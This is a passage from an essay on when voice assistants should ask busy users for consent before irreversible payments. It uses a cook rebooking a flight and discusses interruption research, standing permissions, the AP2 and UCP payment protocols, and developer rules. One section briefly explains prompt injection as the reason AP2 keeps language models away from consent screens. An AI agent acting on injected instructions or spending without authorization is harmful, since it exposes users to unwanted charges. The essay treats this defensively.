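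The model measures time, as if the user could fix every error by redoing the work. Redoing the work can't recover the payment for a non-refundable ticket, so an assistant needs to check with the user before paying, whatever the timetable. Up to that point it can work alone. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes an assistant called Gumbo that follows this approach. If Gumbo suggests renting a suit, it can search for shops and present the results, but it does not carry out actions with irreversible side effects, such as placing the order. A flight assistant could compare fares and fill in the form while the cook is busy, leaving only the purchase decision for later.

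Another approach is to limit the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, gave agents an interruption budget, a maximum number of questions per task. They tested eight language models in online shopping and in customer service for retail, airlines and telecoms. Each question counted as one unit of the user's attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. Asking a customer to confirm the only order they have placed would count as not worth asking, because the agent could look it up.

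Limiting the agents to between one and three questions cut attention cost by 36% to 73%, while they kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned without a limit. Without a limit, they asked fewer than three questions per session on average, so much of the reduction came from the sessions with the most questions. Checking each question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut attention cost by another 13%, with little loss of reward.

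When the budget runs out, the agent carries on without asking, except where a company's rules require confirmation. Without that exception, it could make payments without approval, which would be dangerous. A kitchen assistant could work the same way, with few chances to ask about seats and meal preferences but a requirement to ask before spending money. Fewer trivial questions should also make people slower to start approving requests out of habit, although the experiment could not test this because its users were simulated and communicated in text.

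An agent can sometimes avoid a question by finding the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that lacks one piece of information and can search its records, ask the user, or work on other parts of the task. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Suppose the records have a 50% chance of containing it, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. If that fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 10% chance. Once the agent has finished its other work, the best policy uses two thresholds for the number of failed searches to decide whether to search again or ask.

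Wang and colleagues also find that asking early can be better if the agent has other work to do in the meantime. The user can answer whenever they are free, and the agent can withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. For the flight, the assistant could leave a silent note on the cook's phone, keep checking whether the airline will rebook the cook at no charge, and delete the note if it will.

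The model's main weakness when applied to spoken permission is its assumption that every human answer is correct. People in the model are either available or not, but the cook is available enough to say "yeah" and too busy to take in the price. If hurried answers are often wrong, asking early by voice is less appealing. A note on a phone avoids the problem because the cook can read it when they have time.

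Voice models can't yet reliably judge when something is important enough to interrupt. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) tested five families of openly available full-duplex models on 40 everyday monologues in synthetic voices. The researchers varied one sentence in each monologue so that the speaker asked the model a question, made a false claim, mentioned doing something dangerous, or said nothing unusual.

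PersonaPlex, one of the more responsive models, started speaking after 34% of direct questions, 16% of dangerous statements and 10% of ordinary ones. It started speaking 83% of the time when the speaker fell silent for a second and a half. Telling the models in advance to interrupt if they heard anything unsafe made almost no difference. In a separate test, the researchers gave PersonaPlex and Moshi ten seconds of silence to respond. Only 7% of PersonaPlex's replies to dangerous statements and 4% of Moshi's warned the speaker or suggested something safer.

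Peng and colleagues did not test commercial models, which may do better. But a model that speaks mainly when it detects silence would speak at bad moments in a kitchen, where the cook may have stopped talking because the oil has started to smoke. It would be safer to leave the timing to separate software that tracks deadlines and hazards, and to let the voice model handle the conversation once it starts.

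Apart from the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, this research on agents used simulated users, synthetic speech or mathematical models. None of it measured how well a busy person understood a spoken request, so it is a better guide to what an agent should ask than to when it should ask aloud.

### Second-guessing an adult's yes

One objection to waiting is that it is paternalistic. The cook is an adult who said yes, and a travel agent who replied "I'll check again when you're less busy" would sound insulting. Under the invented figures, the assistant would bother 750 people who meant yes to protect 250 who didn't.

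The objection applies much more to asking twice than to asking late. If the assistant notices that the cook is busy and holds the offer for ten minutes, it hasn't rejected an answer, because it hasn't asked for one. It can avoid most of the insult by waiting for a good moment to ask. If it has already asked and got only a vague "yeah", it can check the one fact in doubt ("That's 85 euros, yes?") instead of starting again.

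Waiting becomes paternalistic when it takes the choice away. If the assistant has data showing that the seat will sell out in five minutes and stays silent for ten, it has in effect decided for the cook. The deadline in bounded deferral prevents this if it leaves the cook enough time to answer before the option disappears. When the cook gives a clear reply that shows they know the terms, the assistant should act on it, even if the purchase seems foolish.

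People should also be able to choose how cautious their assistant is. LookOut let users set the two thresholds. Few people would want to enter probabilities, but a traveller could tell an assistant to stop double-checking anything under 100 euros. The assistant would then follow the traveller's own view of the risk, including the risk of an unwanted charge.

### Sensing attention without watching people

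An assistant has to sense what is going on in the kitchen to know that the cook is busy. The office software tracked people's computer use and listened for conversation, and the dormitory speakers had cameras. A system that protects people from careless consent could end up monitoring them far more closely than the permission itself requires.

People seem fairly open to speakers that start conversations. In *May I Interrupt?*, an online survey about eight such situations, respondents gave surprisingly positive ratings but raised concerns about privacy. They were rating descriptions and had not lived with the devices. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that an always-present assistant needs an explicit, revocable mandate from its user, or its presence can turn into surveillance. The paper is purely theoretical, but the kitchen example illustrates the difficulty,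 since a mandate from the cook would not cover the child.

The assistant can do a lot without constant monitoring. It has to open the microphone anyway to hear the reply, and in those few seconds it can detect a second voice or a loud fan, then discard that information. It may already have a record of a running kitchen timer. To reveal less, Cha and colleagues blurred their cameras' photos and, when they detected movement, saved only an outline of what had changed.

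The simplest method is to ask, "Have you got a minute for a question about your flight?" This briefly interrupts the cook, but it requires no new sensor and the cook can easily say "not now." People may overestimate how much attention they have to spare, so the assistant should still check that they understand expensive purchases. Even so, it would be hard to justify a camera that watched the kitchen all day to improve the timing of a few purchases a month. In the study that used a camera, simple movement detection barely beat random timing.

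### A queue of questions

If an assistant holds every question until the cook is free, the cook may face nine of them after dinner. The cook might then approve them all just to get rid of them, and those approvals would be no more meaningful than the distracted ones the assistant was trying to avoid.

The models for single decisions don't account for this problem. Gumbo used Horvitz's method to decide which suggestions to make, but its developers found that too many still got through because the method evaluates each suggestion separately. Whether a suggestion is worth making depends on how many others the user has just received. The developers added a limit of one suggestion a minute, a rate that might suit a computer screen but would be intolerable from a speaker.

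Grouping messages can help. Horvitz and colleagues weigh the combined value of several messages against the disruption of one slightly longer interruption, so a bundle may be worth delivering even when no single message in it is. This works well for news. For permissions, the assistant can announce the questions together ("I have three questions, and one is about money") but should get a separate answer to each, because a single "yeah" to three offers is even weaker evidence of consent than a "yeah" to one.

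Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, warn that grouping can also delay an urgent decision. They propose keeping non-urgent questions quietly available until the user returns and giving urgent ones a stronger signal. In their desktop prototype, a question appears at the edge of the screen without taking over the keyboard, and stays until the user reads or dismisses it. They have not tested the design with users. A smart speaker could similarly use a small light or send the question silently to a phone.

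A shorter queue is better still. The assistant should delete expired offers and questions it can answer from its records. It should also readily drop offers nobody asked for, such as a seat upgrade. It can then sort the rest by deadline, earliest first, which would put the flight near the top.

### When the deadline arrives and nobody can attend

Sometimes the deadline comes while the cook is still busy, or the driver is joining a motorway, or nobody answers at all. The assistant then has to choose between acting on poor evidence and letting the chance go. A reasonable rule has four parts:

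1. Take any useful step that is free and easy to undo, such as placing a free hold on the seat.
2. If it is safe to interrupt, ask one short question that includes the price and the deadline: "The last seat is about to go. Do you want to pay 85 euros for it, with no refund?" If the person has named somebody else who can decide, try them too.
3. Act on a clear yes to that question, even from someone who is busy.
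4. If there is no clear answer, don't spend the money, and tell the person afterwards what happened.

The third part follows from the calculation. When the option is about to disappear, waiting has no benefit, so a yes that is real 75% of the time is enough for this purchase, where the threshold is 68%. If a mistake cost twice as much, the threshold would be about 81% and the same yes would not be enough. Asking a short question that includes the price should also make the yes more reliable.

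The fourth part can leave the traveller paying for a hotel if the airline has cancelled the original flight and the last seat home sells out. An assistant that bought the seat would often be doing what the traveller wanted. But sellers control many of these deadlines and have good reason to exaggerate them. If silence and urgency were enough to authorize a payment, sellers would soon put a two-minute deadline on every offer. Researchers who treat patients first and ask for consent later need a medical emergency and a patient who can't easily answer, and losing a fare is rarely that serious. Travellers who would rather risk an unwanted purchase can give the assistant standing permission before the trip.

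The rule is about spending and should not delay warnings. If the pan seems to be on fire, the assistant should speak at once, because a loud false alarm would only annoy people for a moment, while silence could let the house burn down. If the household has connected an electric hob, the assistant could also turn it off without waiting for an answer, because the cook can quickly turn it back on.

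## Acting without a fresh answer

When an assistant can't get a clear answer from a busy cook, it can take a step the cook can undo, delay a payment so the cook can cancel it, send the question to a phone, or do nothing. It may also already have permission, if the cook gave it before starting dinner.

### Steps the cook can undo

A provisional step, such as saving a message as a draft or holding a seat on a flight, keeps an option open without committing to it. American rules require airlines to hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or let passengers cancel free within 24 hours, but only for flights at least a week away. The cook's flight leaves tomorrow, so a hold would depend on the airline's own policy.

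Online shops offer a weaker option, a prepared order that doesn't reserve the item. Google, Shopify and other companies developed the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for buying through AI agents. Under its *Checkout Capability*, an assistant can fill in an order until the seller marks it ready to complete, then stop. The session lasts six hours by default, long enough for someone to finish dinner first, but the item can sell out in the meantime.

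A provisional step is harmless only if the cook finds out about it in time. If free cancellation ends at midnight, a cook who learns of the booking after that is charged for it. Holds also affect other travellers. If thousands of assistants held seats whenever their owners were busy, flights would look fuller than they were, and airlines would probably start charging for holds. An assistant needs separate permission for any hold that costs money.

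### Delaying the payment

Gmail lets people take back an email for up to 30 seconds after they press "send". This works because they are looking at the screen and know they have sent something. A cook who has said "yeah" may need much longer. If the fare is good until midnight, the assistant could keep a cancel button on the cook's phone until eleven and then pay.

The delay has to come before the assistant sends the order. Once a seller has accepted an order under UCP, the assistant is not allowed to try to cancel it while there is still a way to finish the purchase. Even a permitted cancellation can arrive too late, and the assistant can't treat the order as cancelled until the seller confirms it. A cook who shouts "stop" after the seller has accepted may therefore silence the assistant without cancelling the order.

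If the cook hasn't agreed to anything yet, sending the question to a screen is better than a delay, provided they can use the screen before the offer expires. A summary after dinner can report what the assistant did under an existing permission, but it can't authorize a payment already made, even if the cook reads it and doesn't complain.

Whether the assistant can safely do nothing about the flight depends on what the airline has done. If the departure has moved by twenty minutes, the cook loses little by keeping the original booking, but if the airline has cancelled the flight, doing nothing could leave the family stranded. People who worry about being stranded can decide in advance what the assistant should do.

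### What makes a standing permission real

A standing permission is advance authorization for a defined class of actions, within stated limits. The cook might have told the assistant on Monday, "If the airline changes Friday's flight, move me to another one that day, for up to 100 euros in total. Non-refundable is fine. This lasts until I board."

That sentence has a scope, a spending limit and an expiry, so it is clear what the cook has permitted. "Look after my travel" has none of these, so it is unclear whether it covers a 900-euro ticket. The limit should apply to the total as well as to each purchase, since ten changes at 100 euros each would cost 1,000 euros. The expiry matters because people forget permissions they no longer use.

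The cook also needs an easy way to withdraw the permission and a report each time the assistant uses it. These safeguards matter for later purchases, because someone who never learns that the assistant is spending money won't know to stop it, but they don't affect whether the first purchase was authorized. Withdrawing permission should be easier than granting it. If the assistant hears "stop changing my flights" and can't tell whether the cook or the child said it, it should stop and check later, because a mistaken pause usually does less harm than a mistaken purchase.

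All this assumes that the cook was paying attention on Monday. If the assistant asks "Shall I handle these from now on?" while the cook is frying onions, one careless "yeah" could authorize a series of payments. The assistant should therefore take more care over a standing permission than over any single purchase under it, and the best time to set one up is a quiet moment with a screen.

Software outside the language model should enforce the limits, so the model can't reinterpret them. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose declaring an application's permitted behaviour in advance, with checkpoints where it pauses for a person's approval. The cook's 100-euro limit could be one checkpoint.

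### Broad and dynamic consent

Medical researchers face a similar choice when they store blood samples for studies nobody has planned yet. With broad consent, donors agree once to a general range of future research. With dynamic consent, donors use a website or app to make new choices as studies arise, and can change their earlier ones.

American federal research rules allow broad consent if the request describes the research well enough for a reasonable person to expect the kinds of study that follow. If donors won't be told about individual studies, researchers must say so and add that donors might have refused some of them. A standing permission could meet the same test. A reasonable person would expect the cook's instruction to cover moving to a later flight, but not buying travel insurance.

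Disputes can arise when consent wording is broader than people understand it to be, as in the Havasupai case. From 1990, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood for what many of them understood to be diabetes research. The consent form referred to behavioural and medical disorders, and researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestry. Arizona State University returned the remaining samples and paid $700,000 in a 2010 settlement. A permission to "manage travel disruptions" could cause a similar dispute on a smaller scale, because the company may read it far more widely than the cook did.

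Dynamic consent reduces that risk by asking about each use. Kaye, Whitley and colleagues argue in *Dynamic consent* (2015) that it lets participants follow what happens to their data and revise their choices. Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg warned in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research* (2013) that frequent requests could make consent routine and shift responsibility from ethics committees to participants. The same objection applies to an assistant that asks about every purchase. People who approve coding agents' commands all day seem to stop checking them.

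When research donors give broad consent, an ethics committee commonly reviews later studies on their behalf. Nobody independent reviews the flight an assistant chooses for a cook, and the assistant's maker may earn commission, so the cook's consent needs narrower limits than a donor's. A mixture of the two models would suit most people, with standing permission for ordinary changes and a new question for anything unusual.

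### When circumstances have changed

Suppose the child falls ill on Thursday and the cook tells the assistant to cancel Friday's hotel. That evening the airline changes the flight. The 7:40 costs 85 euros and meets every condition the cook set on Monday, but the cook probably no longer wants to fly.

Agency law governs people (agents) who act for others (principals). Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent's authority depends on what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want when acting, not only when instructed. A human assistant who knew about the hotel could not rely on Monday's words alone. Software isn't a legal agent in this sense, but the company behind it has the same information, so it makes sense for the company to follow the same rule.

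The assistant should ask again if it knows, or has good reason to know, of a change that would probably have mattered to the cook on Monday. If the cook hasn't mentioned the illness, the permission still holds, much as a volunteer's consent to a drug trial can remain valid despite a risk that nobody had discovered. The assistant also doesn't need to ask about a price rise from 60 to 85 euros, because the cook set a limit to allow for that. But if the airline starts offering free rebooking, the assistant should take the free seat or ask, because the cook agreed to pay when rebooking wasn't free.

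The assistant can apply this test using what the cook has told it and what it needs for the booking, without listening for signs of illness.

### How payment protocols record authority in advance

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, is now taking over AP2's development. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the protocol records permission in signed digital documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay.

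Each mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate approves one finished order at one price. An open mandate sets limits for an order that doesn't exist yet, so it is a standing permission in a form that machines can check. It works in five steps:

1. The agent repeats back what it thinks the user wants it to buy.
2. The user approves the limits on a screen and confirms their identity, for example with a fingerprint.
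3. The agent later finds an order that seems to fit and signs a closed mandate for it.
4. The seller and the payment companies check the order against the limits that concern them.
5. Each returns a signed receipt, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

The table shows how far AP2's standard fields cover the cook's instruction.

| What the cook wants to permit | AP2 field | What the field leaves open |
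|---|---|---|
| Only this airline | Allowed merchants, allowed payees | Nothing |
| Another flight on Friday | Line items, which list acceptable products by identifier | Flights the assistant couldn't list on Monday |
| No more than 100 euros at a time | Amount range | Nothing, if everyone uses the same unit |
| Two changes at most, for 100 euros in total | Agent recurrence, budget | Nothing |
| Payment from one card | Allowed payment instruments | Nothing |
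| Permission ends on Friday | Expiry | Whether the cook still wants to travel |
| An evening departure | None | Everything |
| Non-refundable fares are fine | None | Everything |

The "execution date" field limits the payment date, not the departure date. The line-items field works better for shoes than for flights, because the cook could list every seat on sale on Monday but not one that the airline adds on Thursday. Leaving out the line-items field would let the assistant buy anything the airline sells within the price limit, including an upgrade on the wrong flight.

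AP2 is also inconsistent about the amount field, defining the maximum as a whole number of cents but giving it as 100.50 in one example. If an assistant writes 8500 to mean 85 euros and a seller's software reads it as euros, the limit becomes 8,500 euros.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets developers add the missing fields by defining new constraints, as long as they specify the format and how to check it. An airline group, for example, could add a constraint for refundable fares. If a seller's software doesn't recognize a constraint, it must treat the check as failed. The seller can then bring the user back to approve the finished order. This is a sensible default because the user is asked before any payment goes through.

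The order can at least include the refund rule, because UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* has an optional field for return and refund terms. The seller signs the whole order, and that signature would prove which terms the seller offered, but AP2 has no standard field that lets the cook reject an order because of them.

The assistant would therefore need a new yes from the cook if the flight cost more than the limit, if it couldn't identify the flight as one the cook had accepted, or if the cook cared about terms that the mandate didn't cover. It would also need one after the child fell ill, even though every signature and limit would still be valid. A seller can also require a new yes, as in UCP's example of an order over $500 that needs the buyer's review.

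The documentation recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. Its sample mandates last one hour, but the cook's mandate would have to last from Monday to Friday. The documentation also recommends notifying users even when an agent acts on its own, and giving them a way to manage their active mandates.

### Why "yeah" would not be enough under AP2

Under AP2, users must give informed consent through a "Trusted Surface", an interface that shows them the terms. No language model may handle communication with this interface, because AP2 treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. The design is based on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or message take control of an agent.

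So if the assistant's conversational model registers a "yeah" in response to "Shall I?", that reply could only start the process; it can't create a mandate. The cook would then approve the flight on a phone, or the assistant would rely on an open mandate that the cook had approved earlier. This removes most of the risk that a misheard word will trigger a purchase.

UCP lists voice among the ways people can shop, but neither protocol explains how a device without a screen should show anyone the terms. A fixed recording followed by a keypad code might qualify, since no language model would be involved, but it could still play to a cook who wasn't listening. An earlier 2026 version of UCP's *Checkout Capability* has a rule that could help. It lets sellers mark a warning that the assistant must display beside the item and may not hide, and an assistant that can't do this must send the buyer to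 the seller's own page. If an airline marked its refund rule this way, a smart speaker without a screen would have to send the buyer to the airline's page.

Even a valid mandate doesn't show that the user understood it. UCP allows an arrangement in which the company that runs the assistant signs with its own key after the user consents, and the seller trusts that signature. If the company designs its consent screen carelessly, the signature will securely record a tap that the user gave little thought to. The patient suing Sharp HealthCare makes a similar complaint about automatic statements in his medical notes.

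Neither protocol is ready for the flight. Handa (2026) shows UCP expanding from shops to food ordering and lodging, with no separate version for air travel. Yokota (2026), in *When AI Helps You Shop, How Do You Confirm an Order*, reports that Google is gradually introducing its new UCP integration tools in the United States, with Australia and Canada to follow in early 2027. Yokota also warns that deciding to buy and placing an order are separate events. An assistant should report them separately, because "Done" is false while the seller is still processing the order.

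### What developers tell their models

Protocols limit what an agent can pay for, but the model still decides when to ask. Developers publish rules for that as well.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, as revised in September 2025, tells models to act on their own only within an agreed scope. The scope covers which goals the model may pursue, which side effects (including spending) are acceptable, and when the model must pause for approval. It also needs a time limit, after which work stops unless the user renews the scope. Such a scope closely resembles a standing permission. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. It asks Claude to avoid needless waiting on long tasks, but says that pausing for confirmation is usually most worthwhile right before a destructive action.

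Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct puts human control above finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published in September. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

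The three would probably agree that an assistant without permission should not buy the non-refundable seat while the cook is unavailable. They differ more on what it should do instead. Anthropic encourages Claude to find a way to ask someone, make reversible choices and keep working, which would favour holding the seat. OpenAI's time limit would eventually stop the work. Under Microsoft's priorities, the assistant would stay within the rules even if that meant a missed flight.

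OpenAI's document tells models to keep spoken replies conversational and to handle interruptions gracefully, but it doesn't say when a spoken "yeah" counts as approval or what to do if the speaker seems distracted. Anthropic's constitution has no specific rule for either situation. The priorities that THE Journal reports from Microsoft's draft are about control, and none is specific to speech.

Anthropic's rule on relayed approvals is still useful for voice. If an AI agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved, not as the approval itself. When the model that talks to the user passes "user approved" to a model that carries out tasks, the second model should be able to check what the user said and which offer they were answering.

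### "I'll do it unless you say stop"

An assistant could announce what it will do and treat silence as permission. This is defensible, since people who live together often do the same ("I'm ordering pizza unless anyone objects") and it spares a busy person from replying. Most people who stay silent may be happy with the result.

In *Tacit Consent and Political Obligation*, A. John Simmons (1976) accepts that silence can be real consent. In his example, a board's chair announces a new meeting time and asks for objections, and nobody speaks. The members' silence counts as consent because they know the chair is asking for their agreement, have a reasonable and clearly defined time to object, can object easily, and would not suffer badly for doing so.

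The cook may fail the first of these conditions, since someone who didn't hear the announcement doesn't know that their silence means anything. The other conditions depend on the first, because a one-minute limit, for example, doesn't help a person who doesn't know the minute has started.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the assistant tells 1,000 cooks that it will pay 85 euros in one minute unless they say stop. Of these, 700 want the payment made, and the other 300 object if they hear the announcement.

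| Share who hear the announcement | Unwanted charges | Silent cooks who want the change | Silent cooks who heard and let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 96% | 86% |
| 50% | 150 | 82% | 41% |
| 10% | 270 | 72% | 7% |

In every row, the share of silent cooks who want the change is above 68%, the threshold above which moving the flight has a better expected result than doing nothing. An assistant that considered only what people want would therefore pay for the change, even when 93% of the silent cooks never heard it. Those cooks may be pleased with the new flight, but they haven't given permission for the change.

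Contract law also generally doesn't treat silence as acceptance. In *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862), an uncle offered to buy his nephew's horse and wrote that he would consider it his if he heard no more. The nephew didn't reply, and an English court held that there was no contract, although the nephew had meant to sell. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive prevents sellers from treating silence as consent to pay for goods that the customer never ordered.

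An assistant can act on silence when the action is small and easy to reverse, such as lowering the music when a call comes in. It may also make a payment on silence if the cook has already clearly agreed to it, and the assistant says it is about to pay and leaves time for a change of mind, because the permission comes from the earlier yes. Without that yes, the assistant would need evidence that the cook had heard, and the simplest evidence is a reply.

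The cook can also tell the assistant beforehand what silence will mean: "If I don't answer within ten minutes, take the cheapest flight that evening, up to 100 euros." The assistant may then act even if the cook never hears the question, because that instruction already gives permission. The announcement only gives the cook a chance to cancel.
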